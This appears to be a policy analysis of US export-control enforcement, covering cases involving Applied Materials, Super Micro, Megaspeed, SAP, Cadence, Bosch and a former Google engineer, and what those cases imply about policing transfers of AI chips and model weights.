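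The rise in penalties that Kessler reported, from $16 million to $324 million, compares calendar years 2024 and 2025. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution from $6 million to $216 million. BIS itemises individual cases only by fiscal year, but the largest ones fall into both periods:

| Fiscal 2025 | Total | Largest single item |
|---|---|---|
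| Civil penalties | $108.1 million | Cadence, $95.3 million |
| Criminal fines | $84.0 million | Cadence, $78.5 million |
| Forfeitures | $81.5 million | John Walker (helicopters), $70.2 million |
| Restitution | $5.3 million | theft of US government optical devices, $2.4 million |

Cadence accounts for $174 million of the year's total, though it may end up paying less because BIS suspended half of its civil penalty until it paid the criminal fine. Walker and a related defendant, Hansen Helicopters, account for another $75 million. BIS describes their case as being about helicopter parts sent to the Philippines, but the charges it lists are aircraft fraud, employing uncertified mechanics, wire fraud and money laundering, none of which is an export offence. Together the two cases make up about $249 million, or more than three-quarters of the $324 million total.

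Without them, penalties would still have risen to about $75 million, nearly five times the 2024 figure. But penalties in 2024 were unusually low. Seagate alone paid $300 million in 2023, which Supply Chain Dive notes is still BIS's largest stand-alone penalty, and a comparison with that year would show little change. Indictments rose 45 per cent, from 112 to 162. This is probably a better measure of how much more work the agents did, because one large company cannot distort it.

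In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that BIS had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in 2025. Again, a single settlement, with Applied Materials, is enough to explain the increase.

### Applied Materials

Annual totals show little about how BIS catches violators, so one has to examine individual cases to see which goods moved, who noticed first, what record proved the violation, how long the case took and what the penalty was.

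Applied Materials is a Californian maker of chipmaking machines with about $26 billion in revenue in fiscal 2022. It sold ion implanters (machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity) to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The company built the core of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and for years shipped most of its equipment to SMIC without a licence because the control list put that equipment in a low category. On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied Materials an is-informed letter requiring a licence for such shipments to SMIC, and in December BIS added SMIC to the Entity List.

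BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes how the company sent equipment to China through South Korea instead of waiting for licences. Since that spring its trade staff had been discussing a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly build a machine for SMIC, then ship it with nearly all the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish and test it and send it on to China. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. Between March 2021 and June 2022 the company made 54 shipments this way. These shipments and two further attempts involved equipment worth $126 million.

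The company's trade department believed that the work in Korea made the machines foreign under a test called "substantial transformation", which comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. The company's software automatically blocked each shipment to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when the machine met the department's checklist. BIS concluded that the machines had remained American, because production began in Massachusetts for a known SMIC order and the Korean workers added few or no parts from elsewhere.

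BIS does not explain in the order how it first learned of the Korean route, but it had clues. Applied Materials applied for more than 100 licences for SMIC between 2020 and 2022, so licensing officers knew how much it wanted to supply the company. Export filings should also have shown a sudden flow of half-built machines from Gloucester to a Korean plant that had mainly refurbished old ones. An analyst who compared the licence applications with the filings could have questioned the shipments in 2021, but BIS does not report that anyone did.

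The proof came from documents that Applied Materials produced during the investigation, including e-mails between managers, SMIC's orders and records of the overrides. The company admitted the conduct, which left only a point of law. Strict liability helped BIS here, because it did not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the rules. None of the 56 charges alleges that it knew, and BIS repeatedly calls the company's view of the law a mistake. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reads the case more harshly, saying that BIS found evidence of active evasion after the letter. The "hyper drive" e-mail supports that reading, but prosecutors would have needed much more to convince a jury, because the company had a written, if wrong, legal theory and software built around it.

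BIS settled the case in February 2026, more than three and a half years after the last attempted shipment. The penalty was $252,500,300, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. The company must also complete two audits, and faces a three-year export ban if it fails to pay or to deliver them. According to BIS (2026), the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work at the company.

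Even the maximum fine may be too low for a company of this size. Applied Materials estimated at the time that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year, about four times the fine. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports that David Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement unit, has argued that the penalties in the 2018 Act "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". The suspended ban is a more serious threat, because about 90 per cent of the company's revenue came from abroad.

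This is the closest precedent for model weights among the hardware cases. The control list didn't require a licence to send these machines to China, just as it now requires none for weights, so BIS had to rely on a letter and the Entity List. It won, but only one of the 56 violations, an attempted shipment in November 2020, rests on the letter alone. BIS's reasoning about Korea might also apply to weights. If a developer trained a model in California, sent it to a foreign subsidiary for a last round of training and passed the result to a listed Chinese company, BIS could argue that the weights were still American.

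### The servers that went through Southeast Asia

Applied Materials shipped openly, in its own name, and was willing to put its legal theory in writing. In the largest chip-smuggling case so far, by contrast, prosecutors allege deliberate concealment. A federal grand jury in New York indicted Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed the charges on 19 March, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw co-founded the server maker Super Micro and sat on its board, Chang managed its business in Taiwan, and Sun was an outside contractor.

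Fortune (2026) reports that the goods were servers containing Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. Exporting either chip to China requires a licence. Super Micro typically assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to a company in Southeast Asia. According to CFO Dive, prosecutors allege that this company and the defendants then hired a logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

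The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and BIS's annual report treats the whole sum as the value of the scheme. Prosecutors make a more specific allegation, according to Converge Digest, that about $510 million of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The total that went to China could be anywhere between the two figures.

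It is not clear who first noticed the alleged scheme. The alleged conspirators expected inspectors and prepared false documents and thousands of "dummy" servers. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the indictment cites video of two people making a warehouse look properly stocked. This evidence is damaging because an innocent buyer has no use for fake servers. It also weakens the case for end-use checks, because an official who counts boxes, or even reads serial numbers, can leave such a warehouse satisfied, and BIS would count the visit as a completed check.

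Prosecutors brought charges about ten months after the spring 2025 shipments, whereas BIS took years in the Applied Materials case. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was a fugitive when the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the case. The charges carry up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro itself, which put its two employees on leave and cut ties with Sun.

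BIS was one of the two lead agencies, and it has worked on smaller cases with a similar pattern. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Florida case in which prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals over alleged exports of Nvidia chips.

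### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The US government rarely discusses open investigations, but it published an account of this one on 17 November 2026, after news reports about ties between Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, whose resignation Nvidia had announced five days earlier. According to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), events ran as follows:

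- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after its own monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials made an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

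The statement describes no later step. Seventeen months after the visit, the departments had announced no charges but promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

This is the only one of the three cases in which the government claims to have noticed first. If the claim is right, BIS deserves credit, though it was possible because an analyst can see when a small company buys far more chips than it should need. The most important records were Nvidia's, which could show what it had sold and to which distributors, but not who used the chips afterwards.

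Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had written to Lutnick two days before the departments published their account. According to MeriTalk, she accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings. She also cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and said Commerce had left this route open.

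The departments' timeline does not really answer her. It shows that Commerce was investigating, which she had not denied, but the only restriction it mentions is the one Nvidia imposed on its own customer. It includes no Entity List entry for Megaspeed and no letter requiring licences. Officials often hold back such measures to avoid alerting a suspect, but that reason was much weaker after June 2025, when agents interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at her office. A better defence would be that the evidence was weak, or that much of what Megaspeed did was legal. In 2025 a Chinese company generally broke no US rule by renting chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean company, and an inspector could have found every one of those chips in its rack.

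### How many chips got through

The departments also count seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025, involving "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. Whether that is a good record depends on how many chips the smugglers moved in total, which nobody knows precisely. In a frequently quoted 2025 estimate for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to work from indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

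The server indictment allows a rough check of the think tank's range. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000 to $500,000, the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in spring 2025 would have held about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. If all $2.5 billion of purchases ended up there, the total would be about 40,000 to 67,000 chips over two years. These figures rest on guessed prices, and the larger total also depends on an allegation that prosecutors have not spelled out. Still, the bottom of the think tank's range looks too low, since one group could have moved 10,000 chips in three weeks.

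If 140,000 chips a year is about right, the largest scheme that prosecutors have charged accounts for at most a seventh to a quarter of the chips smuggled over two years, and less if part of the $2.5 billion stayed in Southeast Asia. The schemes in the other five investigations would have to be very large to account for the rest. So BIS and its partners probably missed most of the trade as it happened, even though every chip had a serial number and had to be paid for and shipped. The charges may still deter others, but they do not recover the chips already smuggled.

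### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese engineers can use chips that were never smuggled into China by logging in to computing power that a company rents out from Malaysia. The rule that removed the control-list entry for model weights in November 2026 was aimed mainly at this kind of remote access. BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

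Its central provision, a new section of the EAR (15 CFR 744.24), requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to the National Law Review (2026), the requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and the threshold is more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A customer counts as Chinese even if only its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and the requirement still applies if an intermediary sits between the data centre and the customer.

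Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The limit of 12 million therefore equals about 760 H200s, or about 330 of the faster B200s. That is far fewer chips than developers use to train the largest models, but plenty to adapt an existing model or serve many customers. The limit applies to single data centres and to "linked" ones that share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, though it could not easily train one large model without linking them.

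The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs authorisation once it starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit. Centres that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which video to play next, is exempt if the provider files a notice with BIS.

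BIS has placed most of the record-keeping on the supplier, which must get the information from the data centre. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier needs records of the centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone from China, Macau or another listed country owns or controls them, directly or through other companies. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping. It must also tell the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence.

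The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers diversion likely. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need a licence if the sale is included in a monthly report giving the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can then compare the reported sales to American-owned data centres in these countries with what its officers find there.

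None of this would have stopped the dummy servers, because people who forge shipping documents can forge customer records too. The rule would help more in a case like Megaspeed's, if the suspicion there turned out to be about renting. BIS could demand the ownership records of every large customer and would no longer need to prove that a chip had moved. It would still need a foreign company to keep honest records and Singaporean or Malaysian officials to let its officers in.

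The records describe customers and hardware, but not what a customer trained, which files it loaded or what it downloaded. A Chinese company that rents 300 B200s in Malaysia stays below the limit and can take home whatever weights it produces, and BIS would have no reason to hear of it. The requirement also applies only to exports, reexports and foreign transfers of chips, so it does not appear to cover chips that never leave the United States, which would leave open the gap for foreign companies that train models in American data centres.

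## Enforcement on software downloads: SAP and Cadence

Buyers of business software log in to the seller's website and download a file, much as buyers of model weights would. The German company SAP in 2021 and the American chip-design company Cadence in 2025 paid penalties to the US government partly over such downloads. Both admitted the facts in writing, so the settlement papers describe in unusual detail how the files moved and how investigators could prove it.

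### SAP's users in Iran

SAP, a German company, sells programs that businesses use to run their accounts, stock and payroll. Many of these programs contain American material, so the EAR and the US embargo on Iran can apply to their sale. SAP admitted in a non-prosecution agreement with the Justice Department (2021) that it had supplied users in Iran without a licence from about January 2010 to September 2017. Such an agreement spares a company criminal charges in return for payment and cooperation.

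Many of these users ran SAP's programs on their own computers. A customer bought a licence and then downloaded the program, and later its upgrades and patches, from SAP's website. Some files came from SAP's own servers and others from an American content delivery provider, which keeps copies of files on many servers so that they download faster. SAP's servers released 19,567 downloads to Iran and the provider released 5,787, a total of 25,354.

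Fourteen front companies account for 24,634 of these downloads. Their registered addresses were outside Iran, but Iranians controlled them, and they bought the software from independent resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia. The other 720 downloads went to 31 customers, mostly multinational companies with lawful operations elsewhere that also used the software in Iran.

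About 2,360 users in Iran logged in to American cloud services, run by companies that SAP had bought since 2011, for tasks such as purchasing, staff records and travel expenses. They didn't need to download anything, so by the reasoning of BIS's 2014 advisory opinion, no software left the country. But the Iran embargo, which the Treasury enforces, also forbids supplying services. The Treasury could therefore punish an American company for letting people in Iran use a chatbot without authorisation, even though the weights never moved. No similar general ban covers services to customers in China.

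### Eleven years between the first warning and the disclosure

In 2006, long before anyone in government noticed the weakness, SAP's auditors found that the company did not identify the country to which customers were downloading its software, and recommended tools to check. In 2014, auditors found that SAP still did not screen customers' internet addresses, which show roughly where a user is. Board members and the lawyer responsible for US export controls received the audit reports. SAP began blocking addresses in embargoed countries in July 2015, although it could have done so years earlier. The content delivery provider also had a blocking function but had used it only intermittently.

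SAP took longer to fix the problem in its cloud services. Before it bought the companies that provided them, its outside lawyers had found that the companies lacked proper export compliance programmes. SAP still let them run separately from its own compliance system, and did not deal with the problem until 2017.

From 2011, whistleblowers, both employees and outsiders, also told SAP that resellers were selling to foreign affiliates of Iranian companies, and SAP did not investigate. Some resellers advertised their Iranian business on their own websites. A BIS analyst could have found those pages with a search engine, but nothing in the agreement suggests that one did. The government learned of the violations because SAP reported them, to the Justice Department and the Treasury on 8 September 2017 and to BIS the following January. SAP did not send people to inspect the resellers until late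 2017. They interviewed staff, reviewed the accounts, and found that senior managers at SAP's Middle East subsidiary had known where the software was going.

The two most important records were the customer's account and the log of its downloads. A front company's account had a Turkish or Malaysian name but its downloads went to Iran, which an automatic comparison would have caught. The download counts go back to 2010, so SAP or its provider must have kept some record of downloads for more than seven years, longer than the five years the EAR require. Investigators also needed the interviews and the resellers' files to show that people had known.

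SAP paid the Justice Department $5.14 million, its entire revenue from the illegal downloads and cloud services. Hunton's *SAP Non-Prosecution Agreement Signals a New Standard for Compliance* puts the total across the three agencies at more than $8 million, which leaves roughly $3 million for BIS and the Treasury together. The penalties come to about $320 per download. SAP spent $27 million on better controls, over three times the total penalties. The case took about three and a half years from the first disclosure.

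The outcome was lenient given that the agreement describes SAP's conduct as wilful, which is the standard for a crime. The Justice Department used the settlement to encourage other companies to confess. John Demers, then head of its National Security Division, said there was a clear benefit to coming forward "before they get caught", according to the department. SAP had some reason to fear getting caught, because it had four audits and several complaints on file.

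### How Cadence's Chinese buyer hid

Cadence, based in San Jose, makes software and machines for designing and testing computer chips, and licenses ready-made pieces of chip design, known as IP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* concerns sales by Cadence's Shanghai subsidiary to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 because the university had used American chips in the TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed were used for nuclear weapons work.

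Cadence's customer database had no account for NUDT, but it had one for "Central South CAD Center" (CSCC), a customer since 2002, at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. That address does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the NUDT campus. Software that compared customer names with the Entity List would have found no match, because BIS did not list CSCC as an alias for NUDT until June 2022.

Between September 2015 and September 2020, Cadence made 56 sales and loans to CSCC, worth $45.3 million. The machines had to be physically delivered, and engineers working for Cadence supervised an installation at the university's north gate in May 2020. BIS gives the date and value of each export of software and IP but does not say how the files reached Changsha. They may have been downloaded, but one technician reported no internet access at the site he visited, so somebody may have carried them in.

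Many people at Cadence knew that CSCC was NUDT. In May 2015 an employee warned colleagues by e-mail to be careful about using the university's name because the subject was "too sensitive". When sales staff invited CSCC's people to training in Israel, they addressed the letters to the university. In one expense report, a salesman named the customer as CSCC and also, twice, as NUDT. Technicians described the site as a military campus.

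Managers outside China also had strong hints. In 2016 the vice-president for Asia wrote that CSCC designed chips for TianHe, and when he repeated this in 2017 a more senior executive replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs. Let's sign them up." In April 2020 a credit manager who had searched for information on CSCC wrote that "there is literally nothing about them in English". Over the next five months Cadence exported another $15.6 million to CSCC, about a third of the total.

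In 2020 BIS tightened section 744.21, its rule on military users. Cadence's American lawyers responded by checking customers more carefully, and that September they were the first to notice the link to NUDT. This is a good argument for specific rules even if BIS rarely enforces them, because a new rule gives a company's lawyers a reason to look. Since BIS removed 4E091, its control on model weights, developers have had no such rule to prompt similar checks.

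The violations continued after the lawyers' discovery ended the CSCC account. Cadence agreed to reassign CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared staff with CSCC, and between November 2020 and February 2021 it transferred to Phytium the software and IP that CSCC had already received. It did this partly by editing a database. An engineering director explained that he would move the customer's entries from CSCC to Phytium and replace the contacts. BIS charged Cadence under General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to sell, transfer, store, use or service an item knowing that someone has already exported it illegally.

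If someone sends a closed model's weights to a listed Chinese company without a licence, a cloud provider that knowingly stores the copy or a firm that knowingly retrains it would violate this prohibition. BIS would first have to find the copy, then show that the provider or firm acted knowingly.

BIS does not explain in its order how it first heard of CSCC, but it must have known by June 2022, when it listed the alias. The settlement came three years later, in July 2025. BIS charged the sales on the basis that Cadence had "reason to know". In its summary, BIS went further, reporting that Cadence had admitted that employees "knowingly transferred" the technology. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy, which the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* dates from February 2015 to April 2021.

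### Downloads by companies that BIS had already listed

Three of the 61 charges against Cadence come closest to an unlicensed download of weights. Cadence had procedures for cutting off customers when BIS put them on the Entity List, but gaps in its systems left three of them able to download software:

| Customer | Period of unauthorised downloads |
|---|---|
| Mikron, a Russian chipmaker | October 2016 to August 2018 |
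| Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company | May 2019 to April 2021 |
| SMIC | April to December 2021 |

Huawei's first unauthorised download came less than two weeks after BIS listed it, and the downloads continued for nearly two years, even though Huawei was perhaps the best-known name on the list. The buyers used their real names, so the violations were easy to prove. BIS needed the date of each listing and a log of later downloads, and it did not allege that anyone at Cadence knew of the violations. A developer that licensed weights to a customer and forgot to close the account once the customer was listed would be in the same position.

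Most of these files were of little use to the recipients because Cadence's programs need a licence key, a code that the seller issues and the program checks before it runs. Cadence's procedures did not stop the downloads, but they did stop the three companies from receiving keys for most of the files. BIS still charged the downloads as exports. Model weights normally need no key, so a developer that fails to stop a download has handed over a working model.

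### What the $95 million was for

BIS fined Cadence $95,312,000, about 88 per cent of the $108.1 million in civil penalties it reports for fiscal 2025. *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell, puts Cadence's criminal penalties at nearly $118 million and the combined total, after credits between the two settlements, at more than $140 million.

It would be easy to read the fine as proof that BIS punishes illegal downloads heavily. BIS does not divide the fine among the charges, but a rough division is possible. Adding up the legal maximum for each violation (the fixed sum or twice the value) from the dates and values in BIS's schedule gives about $100.3 million, and the fine is 95 per cent of that. If BIS took 95 per cent of the maximum on every charge, the money divides as follows:

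| What moved | Charges | Value | Share of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines sold to CSCC | 10 | $22.0 million | $41.9 million |
| Machines (and a little software) lent to CSCC | 22 | $9.9 million | $22.4 million |
| Chip-design IP sold to CSCC | 7 | $10.8 million | $20.5 million |
| Software sold to CSCC | 17 | $2.6 million | $8.8 million |
| Downloads by Mikron, Huawei and SMIC | 3 | none given | $1.1 million |
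| Completed and attempted transfers to Phytium | 2 | none given | $0.7 million |

About two-thirds of the fine therefore relates to machines. Downloads by listed companies, over a combined period of more than four years, account for about 1 per cent. BIS gave no value for these downloads, presumably because nobody had paid for them, so it could only apply the fixed sum. It would probably do the same for stolen weights.

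The result also depends on how BIS counts violations. It treated everything that Huawei downloaded in almost two years as one violation. In SAP's case, the Justice Department counted 25,354 downloads, but Willkie (2021), another law firm, reports 190 apparent violations of the Iran sanctions. At the current maximum of $374,474 each, 190 violations could cost $71 million and 25,354 could cost $9.5 billion. If a developer sent a model stored as 30 files, BIS could charge it with one violation or with 30, which would raise the fixed maximum to $11.2 million. The Cadence case suggests that BIS would charge one, but the order doesn't require it to count that way again.

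### Bosch and the rule on foreign software

In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch settled a case over $72.4 million of sensors and software that two subsidiaries had sold to Huawei. The case is less informative about downloads, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) lists software licences and maintenance contracts but doesn't describe how Bosch delivered the files. Software also made up only $1.9 million of the total, from six sales of a program that protects the electronics in cars. But the case shows how far BIS's jurisdiction over foreign software can reach.

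Bosch made the program abroad. BIS had jurisdiction under its *foreign direct product rule*, which since August 2020 has required a licence for many foreign-made items sold to Huawei if the equipment that produced them derives from certain American technology. BIS counts testing as part of production, and Bosch tested each new release on another company's microcontrollers (small chips that control machinery), which derived from American technology.

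By the same reasoning, BIS could argue that a model trained in Germany on Nvidia chips needs a licence before its developer sends the weights to Huawei. It would first have to show that the weights are the kind of item the EAR cover and that a data centre counts as a "plant" under the rule. It has apparently never brought such a case, and the rule applies only to Huawei and other companies with a special mark on the Entity List.

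Bosch's compliance staff had concluded that the rule covered physical goods but not software. When the American office asked other divisions what they were making for Huawei, it asked only about "physical goods". Software companies that train AI models could easily make the same mistake. Bosch had about 400,000 employees, and two people in its American team worked on US export controls, one of them part-time. Suppliers warned the sensor subsidiary several times that the rule might apply, but nobody there followed up properly.

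The proof again came from the company, which reported itself while it was still investigating and handed over documents. BIS set a penalty of $36,184,680, half the value of the sales, where the law allowed at least twice the value. The Justice Department declined to prosecute but required Bosch to give up its profit of $11.4 million. It credited $7.8 million of the BIS payment towards that sum, and BIS credited the rest against its own penalty, so Bosch pays no more than the BIS figure in total. The Justice Department (2026) also lists Bosch's 66 new compliance employees among its reasons for leniency. Bosch settled less than two years after the last sale, faster than Cadence or SAP.

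### Records that a weights file would leave

A developer that licenses closed weights to a foreign company, to run on the company's own servers, would probably create most of the records that SAP and Cadence did, including a contract, an account in the customer's name, a download log, an invoice and many e-mails. If the customer turned out to be a front for a military university, BIS could build a case much like the one against Cadence, and the invoice would support a large fine.

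Even this case would rest on less evidence than SAP's. Customers in Iran came back for upgrades and patches, averaging about nine downloads a day for more than seven years, and each download was another chance to notice the address. A customer needs to download a model's weights only once, and the file then works indefinitely without further contact. A customer that wants each new version might return two or three times a year.

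Cadence's buyer depended on the seller even more. It needed engineers to install machines and fix faults, training for its staff, and credit. Dozens of Cadence employees dealt with the buyer to provide these, and their e-mails and expense reports proved what the company knew. Someone who receives model weights needs no such help from the developer.

If an employee gives the weights to a friend, or an intruder takes them, most of these records don't exist. There is no contract or invoice, and no sales team discussing the customer. There is also no account in the recipient's name, so the developer can't compare account names and addresses, a check that would have caught SAP's front companies. The developer may have a log showing that a staff account read the file. But engineers and servers read weights files all day to run the model, so the entry looks normal unless the copy went to an unusual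 machine or outside address. The log also identifies only the account, so an intruder using a stolen password would appear as the employee.

Private messages between the two people might prove what they intended. Investigators would need to know whose messages to look for, though, and the two could delete them or use an app that does so automatically. But a company the size of Cadence has to e-mail its own credit department, and its servers keep the e-mails.

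Model weights have no licence key, which removes another kind of evidence. A seller that issues keys has a list of who could use its program, separate from the list of who downloaded it, and can refuse a key when it finds a mistake. SAP could similarly cut off thousands of Iranian cloud users once it investigated. A developer could get some of this protection by encrypting the weights and sending the decryption key separately, but a customer that decrypts the file on its own machines can usually copy the result.

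### Whether BIS can police developers through their own logs

The settlements support a more hopeful view of BIS's position. Large companies keep detailed records for their own reasons, and BIS can subpoena those records or wait for a company's lawyers to find and report a problem. Cadence used a customer name that was on no list, but BIS still obtained a fine close to the maximum by using Cadence's own e-mails and databases as evidence. The case for optimism seems even stronger for AI, because a leading developer has far more reason to guard its weights than SAP had to guard a software patch.

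This is largely right about proof. If a developer sells or licenses weights under its own name, the records would probably be enough to convict it. The threat of a large fine also gives such a company a reason to close old accounts and check where its downloads go.

The argument is weaker on detection. At SAP, Cadence and Bosch, the evidence was in the company's files for at least four years before anyone acted on it. SAP and Bosch reported their own violations, and Cadence's lawyers found the hidden customer. There is no sign that BIS found any of these violations by looking at data. A developer's logs help BIS only after someone at the company decides to read them, and the company has to care about export rules as well as theft. A security team that watches for intruders would have no reason to question a paying customer in Singapore.

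The settlements are also a biased sample. BIS can settle only cases it learns about, so the sample would miss a company that kept no download log, or that found a violation and decided not to report it. SAP's records were good enough for an exact count of downloads, which may be why its lawyers advised disclosure. Nobody knows how many other software companies had similar customers in Iran but never counted their downloads.

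Slow enforcement matters more for weights than for most software. The government settled with SAP three and a half years after learning of the downloads, and with Cadence almost five years after the company's lawyers found the hidden buyer. SAP could block Iranian users in the meantime, and without new patches their software would gradually go out of date. Weights also age as better models appear, but the recipient could have used a copied model during its most valuable years.

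## Files copied by insiders and model weights that leaked

SAP and Cadence held the evidence of their own violations, but when an employee copies a company's files, the company is both the victim and the main source of evidence. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train its models, and prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any model's weights. But he worked for a leading AI developer, stored the copies in the cloud and was building a business in China, so his case is a fair guide to how an employee's theft of weights might be discovered.

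### Nineteen months in a personal account

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its systems built on other companies' chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a custom network card.

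Prosecutors' count of the files was more than 500 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and doubled in the 2025 version. At trial, they presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. The Wire China reports the allegation as 105 trade secrets in over 1,200 documents, totalling more than 14,000 pages. The 2,000-page count probably leaves out pages that contain no trade secrets.

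About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young AI company in Beijing, e-mailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and took part in Rongshu's investor meetings. By the end of May 2023 he had founded another company, Shanghai Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

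Google logged file transfers, including uploads to outside storage services. Software and human analysts checked the logs for suspicious patterns, such as a login from one place and a badge scan in another, and Google limited network access for employees travelling in China. Prosecutors describe these safeguards to show that Google had taken the reasonable steps that trade-secret law requires. But Google did not notice Ding's uploads at the time, and prosecutors allege that he copied the material in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection.

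Google also hosted the copies. Cloud providers do not normally read what customers keep in private accounts, so the files could stay on Google's service for more than a year without anyone there recognising them.

### A conference in Beijing

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google detected it. He told a company investigator on 8 December that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy, and did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

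Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. Google cut off his access, searched his past activity on its network and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed that he was not at the office on three days when badge records placed him there. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. A week later, agents used another warrant to open the two accounts and found more than 1,000 of Google's files in the first.

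Google's logs had contained the evidence for 19 months when an investor pitch prompted someone to look for it. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that Ding had been more blatant than people in similar cases, going on a "marketing spree" for the technology he had allegedly stolen. A more discreet engineer might have left in January with only one upload against him, which he had already explained.

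Google also missed a chance to find the stolen files in December. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so the download came after his interview with the investigator. If Google had searched his full history on 8 December instead of accepting a signed statement, it would have found the files while they were still in an account it hosted.

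### From fourteen convictions to a one-year sentence

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 a new indictment charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Trade secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison per count, and economic espionage up to 15. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

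Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). The jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

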